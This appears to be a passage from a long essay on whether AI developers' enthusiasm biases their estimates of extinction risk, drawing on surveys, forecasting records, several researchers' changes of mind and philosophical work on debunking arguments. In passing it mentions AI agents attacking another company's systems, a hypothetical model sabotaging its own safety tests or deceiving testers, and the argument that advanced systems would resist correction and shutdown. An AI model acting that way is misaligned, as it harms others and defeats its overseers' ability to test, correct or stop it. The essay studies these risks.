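The estimates differ partly because the groups were asked different questions. The tournament asked only about extinction, while the later surveys included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent and disempowerment without extinction at 20 percent would answer 5 percent to the tournament's question and 25 percent to the question put to the safety leaders. At least one of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

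The condition in the Harvard question could matter as much. Suppose an audience member puts the risk at 50 percent if companies proceed unimpeded and 10 percent if governments restrain them, and thinks there is a 75 percent chance of restraint. She should answer 50 percent to the Harvard question but 20 percent to the same question without the condition.

Experts give much higher estimates for smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, either of which humanity would survive. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts see a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but many readers would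 take that to mean extinction.

In one study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included example odds for very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less influenced by such examples, but nobody has shown that their estimate would stay near 5 percent if the question included them.

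The dates also matter, because the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and the safety leaders answered more than three years later. Superforecasters now expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI by 2028 to succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If superforecasters still give extinction a far lower probability than the experts do, doubts about this kind of progress would not explain the difference.

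How each group is recruited probably explains much of the remaining difference. People become safety leaders because they worry about AI risk, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Those people are not necessarily optimistic about safety.

The best-known developers give higher estimates than most AI researchers. Amodei's 25 percent equals the safety leaders' median, and only about a quarter of AI authors gave an estimate at least that high in December 2024. Musk's 20 percent is also above the authors' median. If fascination has lowered these developers' estimates, they would otherwise have been among the most worried people in the field. That is possible, since they may know things that most researchers don't. But critics who say that enthusiasm hides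 the danger from developers can't use these published figures as evidence.

Such comparisons omit developers who have never given an estimate, and those who think the risk is tiny and the question silly may be less likely to give one. An anonymous survey of every technical employee at the leading companies would be far more informative than another interview with a chief executive.

### Employers and risk in other professions

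Psychologists and political scientists have found that experts' views differ more clearly by employer in older industries. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about the dangers of chemicals. Industry toxicologists thought chemicals were more benign than university and government toxicologists did. Slovic and his colleagues called this an "affiliation bias".

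They also found that toxicologists in industry were somewhat more confident in animal tests in general than their colleagues were, but that many of them changed their minds when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer. This looks much more like motivated reasoning than a difference in average estimates does. An industry toxicologist could have good reasons to think that most chemicals are safe, but it is harder to justify trusting a method only until it gives an unwelcome result. Still, if he has strong independent evidence that a particular chemical is harmless, he should doubt any test that contradicts it.

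Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found a similar pattern in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), a study of how 1,011 scientists and engineers viewed nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. This held regardless of the scientists' fields, so the difference can't be explained only by companies hiring more engineers and universities more biologists.

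In the survey, life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear power and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Those whose training was closest to the technology were the least worried, as critics of AI developers would expect. Fondness for it may explain this, but so may a better understanding of it. Life scientists, however, know more about what radiation does to living things. The survey can't show which group judged the risks of nuclear waste more accurately.

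These studies make it plausible that an employer can influence an expert's judgement of risk, but they have the same weakness as the AI surveys. A toxicologist who thinks chemicals are mostly safe will be more comfortable taking a job at a chemical company, so his opinion may have come before the job. Babcock and Loewenstein avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to be plaintiffs or defendants, but nobody can randomly assign careers. Researchers could instead question students before they choose an employer and again some years later. If those who joined AI companies already gave lower estimates as students, selection would explain the gap. If their estimates fell only after they joined, the job would be a more likely cause, whether through money, colleagues or what they learned there.

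Employment is also a poor proxy for fascination. If 30 percent of industry researchers and 20 percent of academics had an early love of AGI, and it lowered their estimates from 10 percent to 5, the average estimate would be 8.5 percent in industry and 9 percent in academia. A survey could easily miss that gap, even though the bias halved the estimates of the people it affected. Equal medians in industry and universities are therefore compatible with fascination having a large effect or none.

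A difference between groups' estimates can show that something other than the evidence they share is associated with those estimates. None of these surveys can link the difference to fascination with AGI, because their questions covered researchers' careers and where they went to university, but not when they first wanted to build a mind.

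## Changes of mind and forecasting records

Following the same people over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different groups. A developer's childhood doesn't change, so it can't by itself explain why he puts the risk at 5 percent one year and 20 percent a few years later. The evidence, his employer, his friends or the money he stands to make must have changed.

Suppose that a person's risk estimate, measured in log odds, is a sum of three parts:

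estimate = a + e + s

The lasting effect of a developer's fascination with AGI is the same in his earlier and later estimates of risk, so subtracting the earlier estimate from the later one removes it. The difference reflects only changes in the effects of the evidence he has seen and of his job and financial stake.

For the same reason, a change of mind doesn't show how large a is. A lifelong enthusiast may have been too optimistic by the same amount before and after the change. Fascination would affect the change only if it altered how he responds to evidence, as it would in a developer who discounts every alarming finding. The claim that criticism and new evidence fail to correct enthusiasts implies that they respond too little in this way, so the most useful cases are people with a long attachment to AI who then encountered new evidence or criticism.

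### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton's attachment to AI is among the longest. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate of neural networks, which most AI researchers then ignored. In 2015 Hinton still thought AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. In the spring of 2023 he shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, without much confidence.

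His main reason was technical. A digital neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights, which engineers can copy exactly. They can run a thousand copies of a model, give each one different text to learn from, and then apply the average of the weight changes to every copy. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he told a conference that May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A physicist has to explain what she knows in sentences, from which her student slowly rebuilds the knowledge. In later talks, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large model can share billions or trillions.

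Computer scientists had been able to copy weights for decades. But Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and by 2023 models with far fewer connections than a brain seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person. Their success made the ability to copy weights more important. This argument is mainly about how capable AI will become and how soon. Hinton's case that AI is dangerous also required the claim that systems able to set their own subgoals would find control useful for almost any goal.

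Hinton says he changed his mind about the risk before he left Google. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving, and he said Google had done nothing wrong. The order of events suggests that leaving his job did not cause his worry. However, he was rich and close to retirement, so he had little to lose by accepting an alarming argument even before he resigned, and nobody recorded his estimate of the risk month by month.

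Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind in the same few months. In a 2023 post on his website about the psychology of AI researchers, and in interviews since, he has said that he had known the arguments for years, and had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject, but did not take them seriously enough. Human-level AI seemed decades away, and he wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer assume that human-level AI was so far off. He has also said that thinking about the future of his children and young grandson helped him get past his wish to feel good about his work.

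Bengio kept the same job, as a professor in Montreal, when he changed his mind in 2023. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, only in 2025, so he changed his mind before he had any new professional reason to be worried. But in his account, affection for his grandchild overcame pride in his research, and neither is evidence about AI. People who explain a past mistake also tend to find a tidy reason for it.

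Both men's changes of mind are evidence against the strongest version of the claim about fascination, that enthusiasts never correct themselves. Bengio's account supports a weaker version, that attachment delays the correction. The two cases are not fully independent, because the men are old colleagues who were reacting to the same models at about the same time.

### What Coxon gave up

Journalists have documented Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in far more detail. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and had what he calls his "wow" moment when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of text. A friend warned him that this work might endanger the world and tried to talk him out of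 it, but he stayed, assuming that governments would slow AI development if necessary.

Coxon had worried about superintelligence for years, but he lost confidence that someone would step in before it arrived. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. Instead, AI's progress in mathematics had persuaded him that "things are speeding up", and the July attack on Hugging Face had made clear to him that "they're not under control". He added that it takes time to absorb such a danger emotionally, much as Hinton had said of himself.

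Coxon had a financial reason to stay at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months there, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any shares, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Ten weeks later the company's shares began trading, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Nobody has published what his own shares would have been worth.

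Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argues that giving up his Anthropic shares shields the researcher from the charge of profiting from the company while telling others not to. It does, but he did not yet own those shares, and he kept a stake in OpenAI that he did own, from his previous job. At Stanford in November he called that stake "blood money" and said he had it anyway because "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him online, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations.

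The evidence changed before Coxon's views did, and he had a financial incentive to stay quiet, so greed is a poor explanation of his alarm. The influence of friends and a desire for attention are harder to rule out. Joe Benton, who had competed alongside him for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon did and later published a similar warning. Coxon says that he made the decision alone and asked for advice afterwards. He gave many interviews, and his announcement reached more than 100 million people, though he could hardly have expected that.

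Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but it gives outsiders less evidence about the companies. Forlini complains that he produced no documents or specific examples of negligence. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that it would. He also says that today's models pose no risk of extinction.

Under the hype thesis, executives should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite, writing that many of them choose sensible-sounding words for the press and that "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is weak evidence because he named nobody.

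Coxon's colleagues had seen much the same things. He discussed his decision with many of them and found that they broadly agreed about the danger but felt the race would go on whatever they did. Evan Hubinger backed his warning and stayed at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Whether someone resigns or stays is therefore an unreliable sign of how high they think the risk is.

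### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman has talked about extinction for longer than most chief executives, and his tone has changed more than once.

| Date | What he said or did | What was happening around him |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | He ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; OpenAI did not exist |
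| January 2023 | Said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us" | Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that month |
| May 2023 | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction | ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous |
| November 2023 | Said he did not think we would all go extinct | Governments had begun to write rules for AI |
| September 2024 | Published an essay on the age of AI that left extinction out | OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion |
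| September 2026 | Agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| November 2026 | Proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people | Investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion |

Between 2015 and early 2023, Sam Altman's stake in AI's success grew enormously while his language about its risks stayed just as dark, which is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial interest silenced him. His stake was also unusual. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and was doing the job "because I love it". If that is true, fascination explains why he does it better than money does, though power and reputation remain possible motives.

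His tone softened within six months of his signing the statement on extinction. No research result in those months showed that alignment was easier than people had thought. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without disaster, which might have mildly reassured him, but the larger change was that lawmakers were now listening and could act on what he said. In 2026 he did have new evidence when he endorsed a slower pace, because his own company's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier. But by then he was also under pressure from his chief scientist's public warning and from Coxon's resignation four days before the endorsement.

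Alternatively, Altman may never have changed his mind, since none of these statements includes a probability. His company's conduct may be a better guide. Alex Bores, a New York politician quoted by Axios, says that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

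### People who did not change, and people nobody hears about

Yann LeCun, like Hinton and Bengio, devoted his career to neural networks when the idea was unfashionable, and all three saw ChatGPT arrive. Hinton and Bengio became frightened but LeCun did not, so neither long attachment to the field nor the shared evidence is enough to explain their views. Having a corporate employer is not enough either, since Hinton was at Google when he changed his mind.

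Wright reports that LeCun is optimistic because he thinks researchers understand their models well enough to avoid big, bad surprises. Wright objects that the models keep surprising researchers. LeCun's opinion did not change when he left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, but this is weak evidence of his independence, because both positions gave him a reason to want AI to succeed.

His views may have stayed the same because his theory is sound and the evidence has not yet contradicted it, or because he is stubborn. Specific predictions help to distinguish these explanations, and one of his did poorly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He could reply that many of them still understand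 the physical world poorly, which is true, but he had predicted that a text-only model would never learn even this example.

Five well-known people are a tiny sample, and the press tends to pick such cases because they are dramatic. Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the reaction to Coxon, since he had revealed nothing new about what AI leaders believe. Many similar warnings had passed almost unnoticed. People who quietly become less worried attract even less attention. Suppose that in one year 200 employees of AI companies become much more worried and 200 become much less worried. If journalists report 5 percent of the first group and none of the second, the public hears only about ten people who became more worried and concludes that everyone who looks closely becomes afraid.

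Evidence and incentives also tend to change together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later left OpenAI in protest, came to expect AGI sooner at about the time he started working there. In a comment Alexander quotes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, he attributed this mostly to having thought hard about the question again, and only slightly to what he learned at work. But a new job brings new information, new colleagues, shares and an occasion to think all at once, so even Kokotajlo could not be sure which of these had changed his mind.

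### Forecasts that came due

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than stories about people, because some forecasts turn out to be wrong on a known date.

In 2016, Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and 352 researchers replied. Alexander graded their answers in June 2023 and was impressed. Six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast, and about as many had come late or were overdue. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

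Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and their forecasts were very poor. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

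The count of nine milestones early and none late slightly exaggerates the panel's error. Its earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by June 2023. It is fairer to count the milestones that arrived so early that the researchers had given less than a 10 percent chance of it, which were eight of the nine. If the forecasts were well calibrated, this should happen to at most about three milestones in 32. The eight errors are not independent, since a single program passed five milestones at once, but the panel clearly expected progress to be slower than it was.

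Alexander suspects that neither panel was really forecasting. Over those six years the median milestone date moved about three years later, as if many researchers were choosing whatever number of years away sounded reasonable. Six years away was a good guess in 2016 but a bad one in 2022, so the same people could seem accurate or inaccurate depending on when they were asked.

Some of the largest errors have emerged since Alexander wrote. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected this in 2037. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the 2016 panel's forecast was four decades too late.

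In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the accuracy of short-term forecasts that AI experts and superforecasters had made in its 2022 tournament. Over all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent and the superforecasters about 10 percent. One of these questions was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The experts had put the probability at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

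Its newer panel shows the same tendency to a lesser degree. In spring 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, published a figure of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

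People who expected a lot of progress after 2022 were closer to the truth than sceptics, but enthusiasts have a worse record over the longer term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. That forecast was too optimistic, and hospitals still employ many radiologists, although his forecasts about general intelligence at around that time were too cautious.

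Being right about the speed of AI progress is also little evidence about whether enthusiasm distorts judgements of danger, because the people who expected fast progress include both Kokotajlo, who is among the most frightened, and many cheerful founders.

### Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored

Accuracy in forecasting capabilities bears on only one factor in a risk estimate. Suppose a sceptic thinks that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving, that alignment has a 10 percent chance of failing if it does, and that such a failure has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. He then puts the overall risk at 0.4 percent. If he learns that he has consistently underrated AI's progress, he should raise the first number. But even if he became certain that superintelligence was coming, his estimate would reach only 2 percent, far below Hubinger's or Amodei's. The rest of his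 disagreement with them is about alignment and the consequences of its failure, and results from the mathematical olympiad are not evidence about either.

The tournament's results fit this. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how high they put the risk of extinction. Someone who trusts the worried experts because they were better at predicting test scores is treating accuracy on one subject as evidence of good judgement on another. It is some evidence, since a person who has thought well about AI's progress may have thought well about its dangers too.

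Extinction itself defeats the usual methods. Forecasters commonly receive a penalty equal to the squared distance between their forecast f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

The expected penalty is smallest when f equals p, so an honest forecast is the best strategy. But if everyone dies, nobody will be around to impose the first part of the penalty. A forecaster who cares only about scores he will live to see should minimise f², which means answering zero. Every year of survival will make the person who said 1 percent look better than the person who said 25 percent, even if the true risk was 25 percent.

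Researchers have tried to get round this by rewarding people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. That encourages effort, but it measures agreement, and a whole profession can agree on a mistake. A better option is to score predictions of events that should be more likely if catastrophe is coming. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who feared AI and people who did not to look for such events together. One of the most useful was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two groups' estimates hardly moved, but they agreed that this was worth watching.

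### A study that follows developers

A better study would begin before its participants had anything to gain from AI. Researchers could recruit olympiad contestants, since three of the six members of Coxon's olympiad team went on to work for AI companies. They could also recruit computer science students and people already at the companies, and measure everyone's attachment to AGI first. They could ask when participants first wanted to build AGI and whether they would be content for someone else to build it. They should ask about general optimism and interest in money at the same time, so that they don't later mistake either for fascination.

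Every few months, participants would privately give separate probabilities for superintelligence, for alignment failing, and for catastrophe if alignment fails. They would include their reasons and the highest risk they would accept. An independent body would keep the answers from employers. Comparing the answers with participants' public statements would also test the hype thesis.

Participants would also say in advance how they would respond to particular results. Suppose a developer who puts the risk at 10 percent says he would raise it to 20 if an independent laboratory caught a leading model sabotaging its own safety tests. Two years later a laboratory does, and he raises it to 12. In log odds, that is about a quarter of the change he said he would make. He may have a good reason, since real results come with details that nobody foresaw. But if strongly attached developers regularly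 changed their estimates less than they had said they would after bad news, and by as much as they had said after good news, while their less attached colleagues did not show this pattern, fascination would be a plausible cause. The test compares each person's response with their own prediction, so their different starting beliefs don't matter.

Job changes would show whether a person's estimate moved before or after they joined a company. The dates on which employees come to own their shares would be more informative, because they depend on when someone was hired and not on news about AI. If estimates tended to rise in the weeks after employees came to own their shares, or after they sold them, money had probably been keeping the estimates low.

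The study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between more and less attached developers, at the usual significance level. Researchers would also have to keep following developers who resign, who may be the hardest to reach and the most informative. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar on a smaller scale. It compared the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in 2025 with those they made nine months later, and found that both groups had come to expect AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society. Adding a few questions about when its experts first became interested in AGI would take little extra work.

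## What a motive shows about the truth of a technical claim

If researchers ran that study and found that strongly attached developers respond too little to bad news, they still wouldn't know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People sometimes believe true things for bad reasons, so a developer who thinks the risk is low because he longs for AGI could still be right.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as sufficient proof that the belief is false. Ward (2010) writes in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published a book on the subject, philosophers have widely agreed that how people discover an idea must be separated from what justifies it. The fallacy is traditionally defined as confusing the two. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting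 its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring structure, and other chemists could test the idea regardless of where he got it.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief has no other support. If an engineer thinks a model is safe only because a colleague told him so, and he then learns that the colleague never tested it, he no longer has a reason to think so, although the model may still be safe. An origin can also support a belief. If everyone on a team believes that a model deleted its logs, and the best explanation is that they watched it happen, the origin of their belief is excellent evidence for it.

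In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis described a related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. He called it "Bulverism" after Ezekiel Bulver, an invented boy who, at the age of five, heard his father make a correct statement about triangles and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis argued that a critic has to prove the mistake before looking for its psychological causes. If a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank, the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic. His wish to be rich is relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong.

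Yudkowsky follows this rule when he writes about his youth, because he had already concluded that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness before he explained why he once thought it did. A critic breaks the rule by saying that LeCun gives a low estimate of existential risk because he loves neural networks, without finding a mistake in LeCun's reasons. So does anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's present fears as a religion he has held since childhood.

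Lewis chose an example that suited his argument, since anyone with the account book can check a bank balance. If the book were locked away and we had only the man's word that he was rich, his wish to be rich would immediately matter in judging his claim.

### Attacks on the person

An *ad hominem* argument criticises the person who makes a claim. According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, introductory logic textbooks call the argument "circumstantial" when it attributes the person's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* lists bias as a separate type, and philosophers who make this distinction usually reserve "circumstantial" for a conflict between what people say and what they do. In their terms, the complaint that developers love AGI too much to judge it is an accusation of bias, while the complaint that Amodei warns about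 AI but builds it anyway is circumstantial.

Neither complaint shows that a claim about AI is false. A smoker who says that smoking kills is still correct. But his smoking might suggest that he doesn't believe it, which would matter to someone with no other evidence about smoking.

Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. In *Personal attack in argumentation*, Walton (2012) says that personal attacks are dangerous but not always fallacious, because a person's conduct, character and motives are sometimes relevant. According to Scientific American, he accepts an attack when the facts about the person bear on the conclusion. Whether an attack is acceptable therefore depends on what the critic concludes from it. A developer's childhood has almost no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it could well bear on whether to accept that claim on his word alone.

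Critics can also use a motive to stop people from being heard at all. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses this as a tactic that silences an opponent and so violates their right to put forward arguments. Rejecting everything developers say about risk because they want AGI would exclude many of the people who know most about the systems, and dismissing all safety researchers as cultists would exclude most of the rest. Either accusation might justify checking what those people say more carefully, but not refusing to listen to them.

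### Arguments and testimony

Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but his dishonesty is irrelevant to whether his argument is valid. Listeners have to rely on the speaker for testimony, but they can check an argument themselves.

The case for expecting a catastrophe from misaligned AI is an argument. Swoboda and colleagues summarise it in roughly these steps:

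1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably find it useful to keep running, protect that goal and acquire resources.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly until it far surpasses people.
4. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it will probably resist.
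5. A superintelligent system could anticipate their attempts and defeat them.

A reader can look for weaknesses in this argument without knowing who wrote it. For example, an aim can be useful to a system that never pursues it. A chess program would win more games if nobody switched it off, but ordinary chess programs do nothing to prevent this. The argument therefore needs some reason to expect that advanced systems will notice such aims and act on them, and researchers can test whether they do. The summary also uses words such as "probably" and "may" without giving probabilities, so a reader could accept every step and still not know whether the risk is 2 percent or 60 percent.

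Swoboda and colleagues took the same approach to the critics of this argument. They reconstructed popular objections to worrying about existential risk and said it mattered little or not at all who had made them. This is the right policy for arguments, because an author's job at an organisation that campaigns against AI risk doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Amodei's 2025 answer of 25 percent was testimony, because he gave no calculation that anyone could check. A listener who wants to use the figure has to ask what Amodei knows, how good his judgement has been on similar matters, and whether he might be inclined to give a higher or lower figure than the evidence supports. His motives are relevant to the last question. They would stop mattering if he published a derivation that readers could check in full.

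Technical arguments often rest partly on claims that readers can't check. A company might publish a careful argument that its new model is safe, with one premise being that the model never deceived its testers in 10,000 trials. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows, but they have to take the company's word for the trials. They also can't check arguments that nobody published. A researcher who hopes for a reassuring answer may produce five sound arguments for safety and never think of a sixth that counts against it. Readers who checked all five would find no fault in them and still underestimate the risk.

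### Cohen's choice of Oxford

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because its cause is unrelated to whether the belief is true. Its conclusion need not be that the belief is false, so a careful version avoids the genetic fallacy.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist household in Montreal and kept much of its egalitarianism. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins separated at birth. One is raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic, and both are still devout when they meet at twenty. They already know each other's arguments and how to answer them. Then each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs if she had grown up in her sister's home. Cohen thinks this should shake their confidence, even though neither has heard a new argument.

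Cohen found the same problem in his own philosophical opinions. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, mostly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate statements that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected this distinction, as did most people of Cohen's generation who studied there. Cohen had worked hard on Quine's arguments and decided they were bad, but he suspected he would have found them good if he had gone to Harvard.

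His argument has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one claim over a rival when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than the grounds other people have for the rival.
3. Many people who believe what they were brought up to believe can see that their grounds are no better than their opponents', and that only their upbringing explains the difference.

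Cohen concludes that such beliefs are irrational. He isn't sure the argument is sound, because it condemns convictions that most people consider reasonable, but he can't easily find the mistake. In an essay that borrows Cohen's title, *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot maintains that the argument is fallacious. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) says that Cohen's case needs more detail, but agrees that anyone who thinks the other side's reasons are equally strong when judged impartially should lose confidence at once.

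AI researchers could easily be in the twins' position. One twin grows up programming and reading about great inventors, and the other grows up in a town poisoned by a chemical accident. Both become AI researchers and read the same papers, but the first puts the existential risk at 3 percent and the second at 40 percent. If each believes she would have given her sister's figure after her sister's childhood, and neither can find a reason to think her own grounds are better, then both have a reason to revise their estimates. Averaging their log odds would bring both to about 13 percent. This kind of argument would therefore raise the enthusiast's estimate and lower the pessimist's, so it doesn't count specially against enthusiasts.

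A developer might reply that, after years of work on alignment methods, he understands the case for optimism much more deeply than his critics do. Cohen rejected this reply. People on each side usually see their own case in more depth, so the developer has no reason to think the case for danger looks any shallower to people who have spent years on it than the case for optimism looks to him.

Cohen allowed an exception for people who can show that their grounds are better. Someone brought up to believe that the Earth is round would have believed it was flat if his parents had taught him that, but this needn't trouble him, because the evidence for a round Earth is overwhelming. A developer who had correctly predicted how often several new models would misbehave, when his critics had predicted badly, could make a more modest claim to better grounds. Nobody has overwhelming evidence about superintelligence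 yet, so the exception does little to support either side's estimate of p(doom).

### When a cause should worry the believer

The philosopher Roger White was more sceptical of debunking. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is part of the cause of his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. Naming a true cause of a belief therefore does not discredit it unless someone also shows that the cause is not a reason for it.

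*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) describes White's argument that whatever is disturbing about Cohen's case comes from disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people who know the same arguments think he is wrong, and how he chose a university gives him no further reason to worry. If White is right, critics of AI developers could leave the developers' childhoods out of their argument. AI researchers already disagree widely about existential risk, which is reason enough for any of them to be less confident.

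Vavova disagrees, because an influence can be harmful even if nobody dissents. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, universal agreement would not be reassuring. Similarly, if everyone who understood AI had loved it since childhood, their agreement that it was safe would be less reassuring than the same agreement among people with varied histories.

She defines an irrelevant influence as something that affects a person's belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some, so she needed a way to tell which are harmful. In her main example, a volunteer watches a video, reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters later write that, for half the participants, the video contained hidden images that led them to misread the data. They can't say who was in which half. The volunteer now has about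 a 50 percent chance of having misread the evidence, and she can't dismiss that chance by reasoning that pets do help, so she must have been in the unaffected half. The experimenters might conceivably have seen such images somewhere too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that they may not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led them to it. Applied to a developer, the debunking argument would run as follows:

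1. His fascination with AGI has lowered his risk estimate.
2. His fascination has no bearing on how high the risk is.
3. He therefore has good independent reason to think that his estimate is too low.
4. He should therefore raise it.

The third step does not follow from the second, because an irrelevant influence may be harmless. A critic also needs evidence that fascination tends to make people misjudge evidence, as the hidden images did. The experiments on motivated reasoning provide a little support for this, but the participants were not developers and their wishes were about other things.

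A little evidence justifies a small revision. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 5 percent, but accepts that there is a 30 percent chance that his attachment has distorted his judgement and that he would otherwise have said 20. Averaging the two possibilities gives:

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent

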